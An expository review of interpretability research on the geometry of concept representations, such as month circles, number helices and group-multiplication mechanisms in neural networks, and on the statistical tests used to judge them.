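A spline joins polynomial pieces smoothly, and it becomes a free closed curve if its ends meet. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) uses splines to find curves in the activations of Llama 2-7b, an open model from Meta. The data are the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020. The method searches for functions of the release date that a linear map can predict from the activations, and then for the directions that encode them. It builds the functions from cubic splines with 280 knots (the points where pieces meet),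 and a penalty on curvature keeps them smooth. Restricted maximum likelihood, which is related to the marginal likelihood, sets the strength of the penalty.

This procedure uses no symmetry group, yet the curve affects the model's behaviour. When vectors that trace the curve were added to the activations, the release years in the model's answers moved towards a chosen target. However, the method predicts functions of the date from the activations, so it does not give a likelihood for the activations. To compare the evidence for a spline and a symmetric model, the researcher would have to predict the activations from the date instead.

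A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The researcher chooses a covariance k(s, t), which specifies how strongly a coordinate at label s correlates with the same coordinate at label t, and can then compute the marginal likelihood from a formula. The usual choices of k depend only on s − t, so they reintroduce the symmetry. If 4,096 coordinates are independent draws from such a process, their Gram matrix divided by 4,096 agrees with k to within about 2%, so entries with the same s − t are nearly equal.

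A Gaussian process without symmetry needs a covariance that varies along the curve. For the months, the researcher could replace k(s − t) with k(u(s) − u(t)), where u spaces the months unevenly around the year. This model still describes a smooth closed curve in calendar order but has eleven more free parameters than the evenly spaced version. The evenly spaced version is a special case of it, so comparing their marginal likelihoods would directly test equal spacing.

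The most flexible methods build a neighbour graph, which links each vector to its nearest neighbours, and measure distance along the links. Modell and colleagues did this for the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with ten neighbours per year. Distance from 1900 along the graph put the years in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Rank correlation does not measure spacing, so this result supports only the topology of a line. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* that Isomap and UMAP, two popular neighbour-based methods, do not supply a marginal likelihood.

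| Baseline | What it assumes | Likelihood for the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic polynomial | A trend with at most two turns | Yes |
| Spline or free closed curve | Smoothness | Yes, if it predicts activations from labels |
| Gaussian process | A chosen covariance, which must not depend on the lag alone | Yes |
| Neighbour graph | Nearby vectors belong to nearby values | No |

### Waves in the principal components

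Principal components that look like sine waves often suggest a symmetry in the first place. They are weak evidence, because smooth data without a group also produce them. An example is the chain described earlier, a path in which each step is perpendicular to all previous ones. Suppose that it starts at the origin and has many small, equal steps. If s and t measure progress along the path from 0 to 1, the inner product of two points is min(s, t), up to a constant. This is not translation invariant, since a point's squared length is s and so grows along the path. The eigenfunctions satisfy

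∫ min(s, t) f(t) dt = λ f(s),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Differentiating twice with respect to s gives λf″ = −f, with f(0) = 0 and f′(1) = 0. The solutions are

f(s) = sin((n − ½)πs), with λ = 1/((n − ½)²π²) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

These are exact sine waves, in order of increasing frequency. After centring, they become cos(nπs). The first two then account for 61% and 15% of the variance, and plotting one against the other gives a parabola.

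The path still has one partial symmetry, because the squared distance between two points is |s − t|, so partial shifts preserve distances. Making the steps unequal in length removes this symmetry, but wave-like components still appear. For a chain of points with perpendicular steps of any lengths, component n changes sign exactly n times from one end to the other. This is because the pseudo-inverse of the centred Gram matrix links only neighbouring points, and a classical theorem gives the number of sign changes for such matrices.

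A similar theorem holds for closed loops that link only neighbours. Even if the spacing is uneven, the components come in pairs. Each member of the first pair changes sign twice around the loop, each member of the second changes sign four times, and so on. A cyclic group also requires the two members of a pair to have equal variance. The months' once-a-year wave has unequal eigenvalues, which correspond to an ellipse about 17% longer than it is wide.

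Diaconis, Goel and Holmes described such waves in multidimensional scaling (2008), Novembre and Stephens in maps of human genetic variation (2008), and Shinn in time series (2023).

Karkada and colleagues extend their theory from months and years to the 48 contiguous US states. They assume that co-occurrence between two states decreases exponentially with the distance between their centres. The leading eigenvectors of this model vary slowly across the map, and so do the leading components of word embeddings and of two Google models. They take this agreement as evidence that translation symmetry also shapes the geometry of places. But the states are unevenly spaced, so no shift of the map moves all their centres onto one another. They also chose the model's two constants by eye and report that the eigenvectors hardly depend on them. Many other similarity functions that decrease with distance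 would probably have matched as well.

Rotating the components can make the same subspace look different. Modell applied Varimax, a rotation that makes each component close to zero over most of its range. The top five functions of the release date then separated the decades, and many of the top 32 functions of location in the United States each picked out a state. This rotation would also turn five smooth waves over 70 years into bumps ten to fifteen years wide, so the decades may partly be a product of the method. The state borders are harder to explain this way, and they suggest that the network encodes political geography as well as distance.

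### Number helices and their first baselines

Researchers have described the shape of numbers in language models as a line, as circles for the decimal digits, and as a combination of the two. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted a helix, which combines the two, to three open language models, GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For a number a from 0 to 99, the helix has a linear term in a, plus a cosine and a sine with each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They chose 2, 5 and 10 because they stood out in a Fourier analysis, and added 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. A wave with a period of 100 never repeats between 0 and 99, so only the three shorter periods can show periodicity.

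The test of the helix replaced GPT-J's activation for the first number in an addition problem with the helix's fitted activation for another number. The effect of a replacement is how much it raises the score of the answer that would be correct for the new number. The baselines were the new number's actual activation, the leading principal components of that activation, the helix's circles without its linear term, and a degree-nine polynomial, which has as many terms as the helix. The table gives each fit's largest effect at any layer, as a percentage of the largest effect of the actual activation.

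| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 37% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 39% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 62% | 85% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113% | 114% | 90% | 102% |
| x in x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 44% | 71% |

For addition, the helix keeps 86% of the effect of the actual activation and the polynomial keeps 37%. This is good evidence that the repeating part of the shape matters. A polynomial of degree nine cannot reproduce a sine wave of period 10 between 0 and 99, because the wave crosses zero about twenty times and the polynomial can cross at most nine times. But the polynomial does exactly as well as the helix for division by 5, and nearly as well for multiplication by 1.5. The principal components, which assume no shape, outperform the helix on three of the six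 tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the numbers may have further structure that the helix does not capture.

They also fitted a helix with the numbers in random order and found that it had no causal effect. This relabelling test shows that the order of the numbers matters. It doesn't test for equal spacing, because the fit multiplies the waves by an unrestricted matrix that can stretch every circle into an ellipse. For "add one" to preserve distances, the directions for the line and the waves would have to be perpendicular, and the cosine and sine directions for each period would have to be equal in length. The fitted directions for the waves are mostly perpendicular, so comparing their lengths would be a simple next step.

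### Six named shapes against a cubic

Kumar and colleagues compared shapes by evidence, using the same three language models. Their prompts were additions and multiplications of numbers from 0 to 99, and they recorded the activations at the final equals sign, just before the answer. They kept only the problems that a model solved. They listed 108 concepts, such as the operands, the carries and the digits of the answer, and studied each at five layers with three kinds of preprocessing. Each combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing is a cell, and there are 4,860 cells. The procedure has four stages:

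1. **Decodability.** Average the activations for each value of the concept. Keep the directions in which the averages differ more than they do for shuffled values.
2. **Shape.** Within these directions, fit six named shapes and a cubic polynomial. Select the best named shape if its log evidence exceeds the cubic's by at least 5 nats, which is a factor of about 150. For concepts with six or fewer values, require 10 nats.
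3. **Ownership.** Remove the directions of related concepts, listed in advance, and fit the shapes again. The concept owns its shape if the lead over the cubic grows. Otherwise it has inherited the shape.
4. **Causal use.** Replace the part of the activation that lies in the shape's directions with its average. The shape counts as active if this changes the score of the correct answer by at least 0.5 more than the same change in random directions.

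Without preprocessing, 89% of cells were decodable. Across all three settings, 1,457 cells received a shape fit. In 338 of them, the best shape clearly beat the runner-up and passed checks on stability and held-out error, and it was always a ribbon or a torus. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes steadily with the value, and a torus here is a curve that combines two circles with different periods. The table lists all seven candidates by number of features, excluding the constant. Its last column describes the shapes before the fit stretches them.

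| Shape | Features | Cells where it had the highest evidence | "Add one" preserves distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Circle | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Open helix | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Circle with drifting radius | 3 | 0 | No |
| Cubic polynomial | 3 | 13 | No |
| Torus | 4 | 230 | Yes |
| Ribbon | 5 | 1,208 | No |

The two shapes with the most features won 99% of the cells. The marginal likelihood penalises extra features, but with this much data the penalty matters little. GPT-J solved 8,415 additions, and with that many problems a systematic error of only 5% of the noise in a single coordinate lowers a model's score by about 10 nats. If none of the seven shapes is exactly right, a richer one will usually win because it leaves smaller errors. The median lead over the cubic in the strongly supported cells for the main concepts was 10,866 nats, and Kumar and colleagues say that the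 5-nat threshold does not decide these cases. They could check for this effect by adding a still richer candidate, such as a ribbon with two periods or a spline, and seeing whether it wins instead.

The ribbon's success does not refute the earlier helix finding. The open helix on the list has only one period, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's has four. The two studies also used data from different places, since the earlier helix for an operand came from the operand's own token.

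At face value, the ribbon is evidence against an exact symmetry and for a relaxed one. A matrix still maps each value to the next, as it does for the cubic, but on a helix whose radius changes, this matrix can't be a rotation or a screw motion.

How hard the cubic is to beat depends on the concept. For an operand from 0 to 99, a cubic explains only about 1% of the variance of a circle with period 10, so beating it is strong evidence of periodicity. For a single digit, the circle makes one turn over ten values, and a cubic explains 97% of its variance. A named shape then beats the cubic because of the remaining 3%, a difference that is easy to detect with thousands of problems. Beating the cubic in this case does not show that 9 is next to 0 in the way a cyclic group requires.

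For digits, a torus model with periods 10 and 5 has the first two waves of the cyclic group of order ten as its features, and its curve closes after ten steps. But the published evidence averages over pairs of periods drawn from the detected period, its half, its double and its triple. A curve with periods 10 and 20 closes only after twenty steps, so evidence for a torus does not by itself show whether the digits wrap around.

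Comparing a periodic model with a cubic can establish that the features are periodic, but testing the symmetry requires comparison with a model that is periodic and otherwise unconstrained. None of the seven candidates is such a model. For the operands, it could combine a smooth trend with one free position for each final digit, repeated every ten numbers. The Gram matrix of the ten positions has 55 distinct entries, which cyclic symmetry would reduce to six. If the unconstrained model had more evidence than the symmetric one, the network would have a decimal period without a rotation that carries each digit to the next. This could happen if the network represented final digits 0 and 5 differently from the others because people round to them.

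Only 46 of the 108 concepts had lists of related concepts, and the test of whether a concept owns or inherits its shape gave a result in 1,330 cells. The shape was inherited in 1,077 of them (81%), including all 217 cells for answer digits and carries. Arithmetic predicts this for the last digit of a product, which depends only on the product of the operands' last digits.

The figure of 81% needs care because Kumar and colleagues count a shape as inherited whenever its lead over the cubic shrinks, even if it would still be selected. Removing the related directions took away 85% to 89% of the variance on average for the main concepts, and the second fit assumes the same noise as the first. The lead will therefore often shrink even if part of the shape belongs to the concept. The removal can also delete directions that the concept itself uses.

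Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed every criterion. They cover 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, because some combinations passed under more than one kind of preprocessing. The clearest example is the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J at layer 20. Removing the directions of the two digits raised the ribbon's lead from 29,580 to 55,758 nats. Averaging out the ribbon's directions lowered the share of correct answers by 35.5 percentage points. Overall, owned shapes were active about as often as inherited ones (41% and 42%), so a shape can affect the output without belonging to the concept the researcher had in mind.

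### A hidden variable instead of a group

The months may have inherited their circle too, from the season. Karkada and colleagues derive it from a hidden variable t, the time of year to which a piece of text refers. Each seasonal word i has a centre t(i) and becomes more frequent near it:

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − t(i))],

where g is a symmetric bump with an average of zero. If two words are independent once t is known, averaging over the year gives

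P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(t(i) − t(j))],

where K(d) is the average of g(u)g(u + d) over the year. Co-occurrence relative to chance then depends only on the time between the two centres.

This explains why the circle survived when all co-occurrences between months were set to their chance level. If N seasonal words share the variable, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, while the erasure changes only 144 entries of the table. The leading eigenvectors therefore barely change, and they determine the embeddings when the embeddings have far fewer dimensions than there are words. With as many dimensions as words, the embeddings would also reproduce the erased entries, except for the part of the table that comes from negative eigenvalues.

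The paper's abstract describes this experiment as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but the researchers edited the table of counts instead. Deleting the sentences would have been a harsher test, because it would also have removed some co-occurrences of months with words such as "ski".

Another weakness of the smaller version of the experiment is that the researchers chose its ten seasonal helper words partly for following the calendar, which makes the calendar easier to recover from them. They scored each word by comparing its embedding with those of the months, weighting each month by its position on the calendar circle. The full-vocabulary version needed no such selection. Randomly chosen helper words also reduced the error, though more slowly than seasonal ones.

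A defender of the group explanation can answer that the hidden variable has the symmetry built in. The derivation assumes that all times of year are equally common in text and that every word has the same bump g. If the centres are also evenly spaced, the table is invariant under cyclic shifts. On this view, the hidden variable explains where the symmetry comes from and is not an alternative to the group explanation.

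The reply is correct if the hidden variable is uniform, but it may not be. Suppose g(u) = 0.8 cos 2πu, with the year as the unit of time, so a word is nine times as frequent in its own season as in the opposite one. If all times of year are equally common in text, two words with centres a month apart co-occur 28% more often than chance, wherever they fall in the year. Now suppose the busiest time of year is three times as common in text as the quietest, with a smooth change between them. Two such words then co-occur 17% more often than chance around the busiest time and 37% more often around the quietest. The counts still depend on a hidden variable, but they no longer have cyclic symmetry.

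Measuring the months' geometry more precisely cannot separate a uniform hidden variable from a cyclic group, since both predict the same Gram matrix. Other data could separate them:

- **The pattern of the residuals.** An uneven hidden variable predicts that the entries for a given gap vary smoothly around the year. A researcher could estimate how common each season is from words other than the months, predict this variation, and compare it with the part of the months' table that the cyclic averages leave unexplained. Sampling noise would not follow the prediction.
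- **The reverse of the erasure.** A researcher could keep the co-occurrences between months as they are and set those between months and summer words to chance. If the circle comes from the months' own table, it should stay even. If it comes from a variable shared with other words, the summer months should move closer together in embeddings with few dimensions.
- **Removal from a language model.** The ownership test of Kumar and colleagues could be applied to the months by removing the directions of words such as "beach" and "December holidays" from the activations. A circle that survived would belong at least partly to the months themselves. If it disappeared, the result would be less clear, because the removal might have deleted the months' own directions as well.

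## Rival group explanations of the same trained network

For the months, it is unclear whether a group is needed. One is clearly needed for a network trained to multiply the elements of a group, because the group's multiplication table defines the correct answers. Even there, researchers who agree on the group have given three different explanations of how one kind of network uses it.

Most of the evidence comes from S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five items. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to name their product xy, which means doing y first and then x. Each hidden neuron stores a number l(x) for every possible x and a number r(y) for every possible y. It adds the two numbers and replaces a negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU. The score of a possible answer z is

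Σ u(z) · ReLU[l(x) + r(y)] + bias(z),

where the sum is over 128 neurons and u(z) is a neuron's output weight for z. The network's answer is the z with the highest score.

Three items are enough to show how the explanations work. They have six rearrangements: the identity, three swaps of two items, and two cycles that move all three.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies the matrices of an irreducible representation. For three items, these can be the 2 × 2 matrices ρ that rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle with one corner per item. The network would then work in three steps:

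1. Look up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them in the hidden neurons, which gives ρ(xy).
3. Score each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z)⁻¹.

For the correct answer, the last matrix is the identity, with trace 2. The other five answers score 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1.

In the S5 network they studied most closely, two representations accounted for nearly everything the network stored about its inputs. One was the sign, which is 1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The other was the four-dimensional "standard" representation, the counterpart of the triangle. Traces from these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden activations that encoded the standard matrix of xy, the loss rose from 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 for random guessing.

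This is good evidence that the product's matrix is present and that the network depends on it. How the neurons multiply the matrices is less clear. In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, the matrix of xy explained only 11% of the variance, while the separate matrices of x and y explained 77%. Chughtai and colleagues worked out the multiplication explicitly only for one-dimensional representations.

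### Following one item at a time

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, smaller groups inside the group. For example, the rearrangements that keep the item in place 1 where it is form a subgroup. Multiplying all the rearrangements in this subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset, such as all rearrangements that move the item in place 1 to place 3.

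A neuron can test whether xy belongs to this coset, meaning that it moves the item in place 1 to place 3. The permutation y acts first and moves the item from place 1 to a middle place. Then x moves whatever is in one of the middle places to place 3. Give the three possible middle places the values 1, 0 and −1. Let l(x) be the value of the place from which x moves an item to place 3, and let r(y) be minus the value of the place to which y moves the item from place 1. The sum l(x) + r(y) is zero exactly when these two places are the same, and xy is then in the coset. Otherwise this neuron, or a partner with the signs reversed, is active and lowers the score of every answer in the coset. There are nine such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places. Together they lower the score of every wrong answer without lowering the score of the correct one.

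In S5 the corresponding values are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. Using a measure based on variance, they found that over 99% of neurons took nearly constant values on the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication. They also argued that the two explanations could not be equivalent, since S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations.

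### One set of vectors behind both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described real properties of the neurons, but that neither description was complete. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU step as a black box. Stander and colleagues had omitted the bias, left the output weights largely undetermined, and not specified which values the middle places receive, although many choices that cancel correctly would still make a poor network. Cosets also do not explain why each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, because functions that are constant on cosets usually mix several.

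The missing structure is a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. Wu and colleagues call it a ρ-set. For three items it is the three corners of the triangle, and for the standard representation of S5 it is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has a neuron for each ordered pair of vectors b and b′ in the set, with

l(x) = b · ρ(x)a, r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′ and u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′,

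up to scale, where a is a vector shared by all the neurons. On the triangle, l(x) is the position along a of the corner that x carries to b. Similarly, r(y) is minus the position along a of the corner to which y carries b′. The two cancel when these corners coincide, as in the coset explanation, and the middle places get their values from the corners' positions along a. The output weight is −1 for answers that carry b′ to b and ½ for all others.

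If the positions along a are 1, 0 and −1, adding up the nine neurons gives the six answers scores of 2, 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1 and −1. For the same answers, the traces in the matrix explanation are 2, 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1. The two lists have a correlation of 0.89, so a high correlation between a network's scores and the traces does not show that the network computes traces.

Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's stored values come from a ρ-set exactly when they belong to a single irreducible representation and are constant on the cosets of a non-trivial subgroup. The ρ-sets also explain why networks in the first study learned the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign, although both are four-dimensional. The standard representation's smallest ρ-set has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, whereas the product's has ten and needs 100.

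### Interventions that a false explanation passes

Stander and colleagues tested their explanation by altering trained networks in ways that should either break a coset mechanism or leave it intact. The networks behaved as predicted. Wu and colleagues then made the same alterations to networks trained on the cyclic group of order 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the identity, so the coset explanation cannot apply.

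| Alteration | Accuracy, S5 | Accuracy, cyclic group of order 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the stored values for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the values for x only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

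The alterations have the same kind of effect in both groups, so passing these tests is only weak evidence for cosets, though failing them would have counted against the explanation. Stander and colleagues had considered the result of replacing ReLU with the absolute value especially strong evidence, because it reduced the loss and the matrix explanation did not predict this. But it reduced the loss in the cyclic group too, because ReLU(s) equals s/2 + |s|/2, and in a ρ-set mechanism the s/2 terms cancel when summed over neurons. Using |s| instead therefore roughly doubles every score, which makes an already accurate network more confident.

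### Turning an explanation into a proof

For a more demanding test, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which developed it on small networks that find the largest of several numbers. The researcher converts the explanation into a program that proves a lower bound on the network's accuracy:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
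2. For each input pair, find the margin by which the idealised network scores the correct answer above the best wrong one.
3. For each pair, calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds the limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

The bound is valid even if the explanation is false, since a bad explanation can only lower it. It is harder to get a high bound with less computation than running the network on all 14,400 pairs. For m neurons and a group of size |G|, running every pair takes time proportional to m|G|³, which the ρ-set explanation reduces to m|G|². In its idealised network, scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so every pair has the same margin and step 2 needs only one pair. In step 3, a general inequality limits the error for all 120 answers at once.

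A researcher could use the trained network itself as the idealised one. There would then be no error in step 3, but step 2 would require checking every pair. Like a relaxed symmetry that fits any set of points, this explanation would match perfectly but save no work.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and compared the methods:

| Basis of the proof | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean running time |
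|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

Few networks were near the mean of 50.4%. The ρ-set proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the vector a varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Among the 55 networks with neither defect, the mean guarantee was 91.7%. But the researchers identified the defects by studying failed proofs, so 45 out of 100 is the fairer measure of success. The defects were about as common in networks trained on rearrangements of four items (48%) and much more common in those trained on even rearrangements of five (78%).

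A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the coset proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves unspecified. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. Small errors with no pattern cause a similar problem, since a worst-case proof must allow for all of them adding up. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies these errors as a key obstacle to the method.

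The running time also excludes the work of finding the explanation. Wu and colleagues used an automated procedure to assign each neuron its representation and vectors. Because one step was unreliable, they ran the procedure several times per network and kept the result with the highest bound.

### Proofs compared with description lengths

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way of assessing accuracy and simplicity together. As with the two-part code for the months, an explanation does well if it is short and leaves little unexplained. But the code measures how well a structure compresses the shape of the activations, whether or not the network uses that shape, while the proof measures how much of the network's behaviour follows from the structure.

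The code and the proof also treat errors differently. Every deviation adds bits to the code in proportion to its squared size. A deviation has no effect on the proof's guarantee for an input while the error limit stays below the margin, but once the limit exceeds the margin, the proof no longer covers that input. A network with an uneven ρ-set could therefore have a longer code and still get a guarantee of 100%.

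Choosing a labelling of the months afterwards adds 23.3 bits to the code. The proof needs no such correction, because no labelling can raise its guarantee above the network's true accuracy, however many a researcher tries.

### Which representations a network learns

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, address why training produces a particular mechanism, which a proof about the trained network does not explain. Their networks multiply k group elements in order and have one hidden layer, polynomial activations in place of ReLU, and starting weights close to zero. They prove that such a network learns the irreducible representations one at a time, assuming that each neuron keeps to a representation once it has begun to learn it. The order of learning depends on how the researcher encodes the group elements as vectors.

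If each element has its own coordinate, as in the S5 experiments, a real representation of dimension n has priority proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2). For three items, the sign's priority is therefore 1.4 times that of the triangle's representation when k = 2, and 4 times when k = 5. In their experiments, the sign came first, and the delay before the triangle's representation grew with k. But they also changed the starting weights with k, and the learning rate between k = 2 and k = 3, which could have affected the delay.

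This formula cannot explain why networks prefer the standard representation of S5 to its product with the sign representation, because both have dimension four. The sizes of their ρ-sets can explain this preference, which suggests that the number of available neurons or the use of ReLU also matters. Marchetti and colleagues regard their own solution as essentially equivalent to ρ-sets because it builds each neuron from rank-one matrices, or pairs of vectors. But the ρ-set explanation also requires the group to permute the vectors.

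Some groups allow other mechanisms. Marchetti and colleagues cite 2026 work by McCracken and colleagues on networks that add numbers modulo p using smaller remainders. This could also work for the months, since the remainders from dividing a month's number by 3 and by 4 together identify the month. Marchetti and colleagues leave extending their work from groups to semigroups, where a move such as a reset cannot be undone, for future research.

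### Concepts without a multiplication table

All these results rely on conditions that language rarely meets. Stander and colleagues list among their advantages that they could run every possible input, that the network was small, and that mathematicians already understood the task thoroughly. Even so, the first two published explanations of the network were incomplete. So even if we showed that the Gram matrix for the months has cyclic symmetry, we would still not know how a language model uses the circle.

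The proof method also needs a correct answer for each input. Some questions about months have one, such as which month comes three months after November. There are only 144 questions of this form, so asking a model all of them is far easier than proving anything about its billions of weights. But Karkada and colleagues revealed the circle with the sentence "The month of the year is", which has no single correct continuation, and neither does a sequence of chords. A researcher could try to bound the model's prediction error instead of its accuracy, but Wu and colleagues did not get meaningful bounds when they tried this for their small networks, using the loss.

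Their control experiment is easier to transfer. Suppose altering the circle of months changes a language model's answers as a cyclic group predicts. A researcher could make the same alteration to the curve of historical years, on which no cyclic group acts in calendar order. If the answers about years changed in the same way, the result for the months would not be evidence of a cyclic mechanism.
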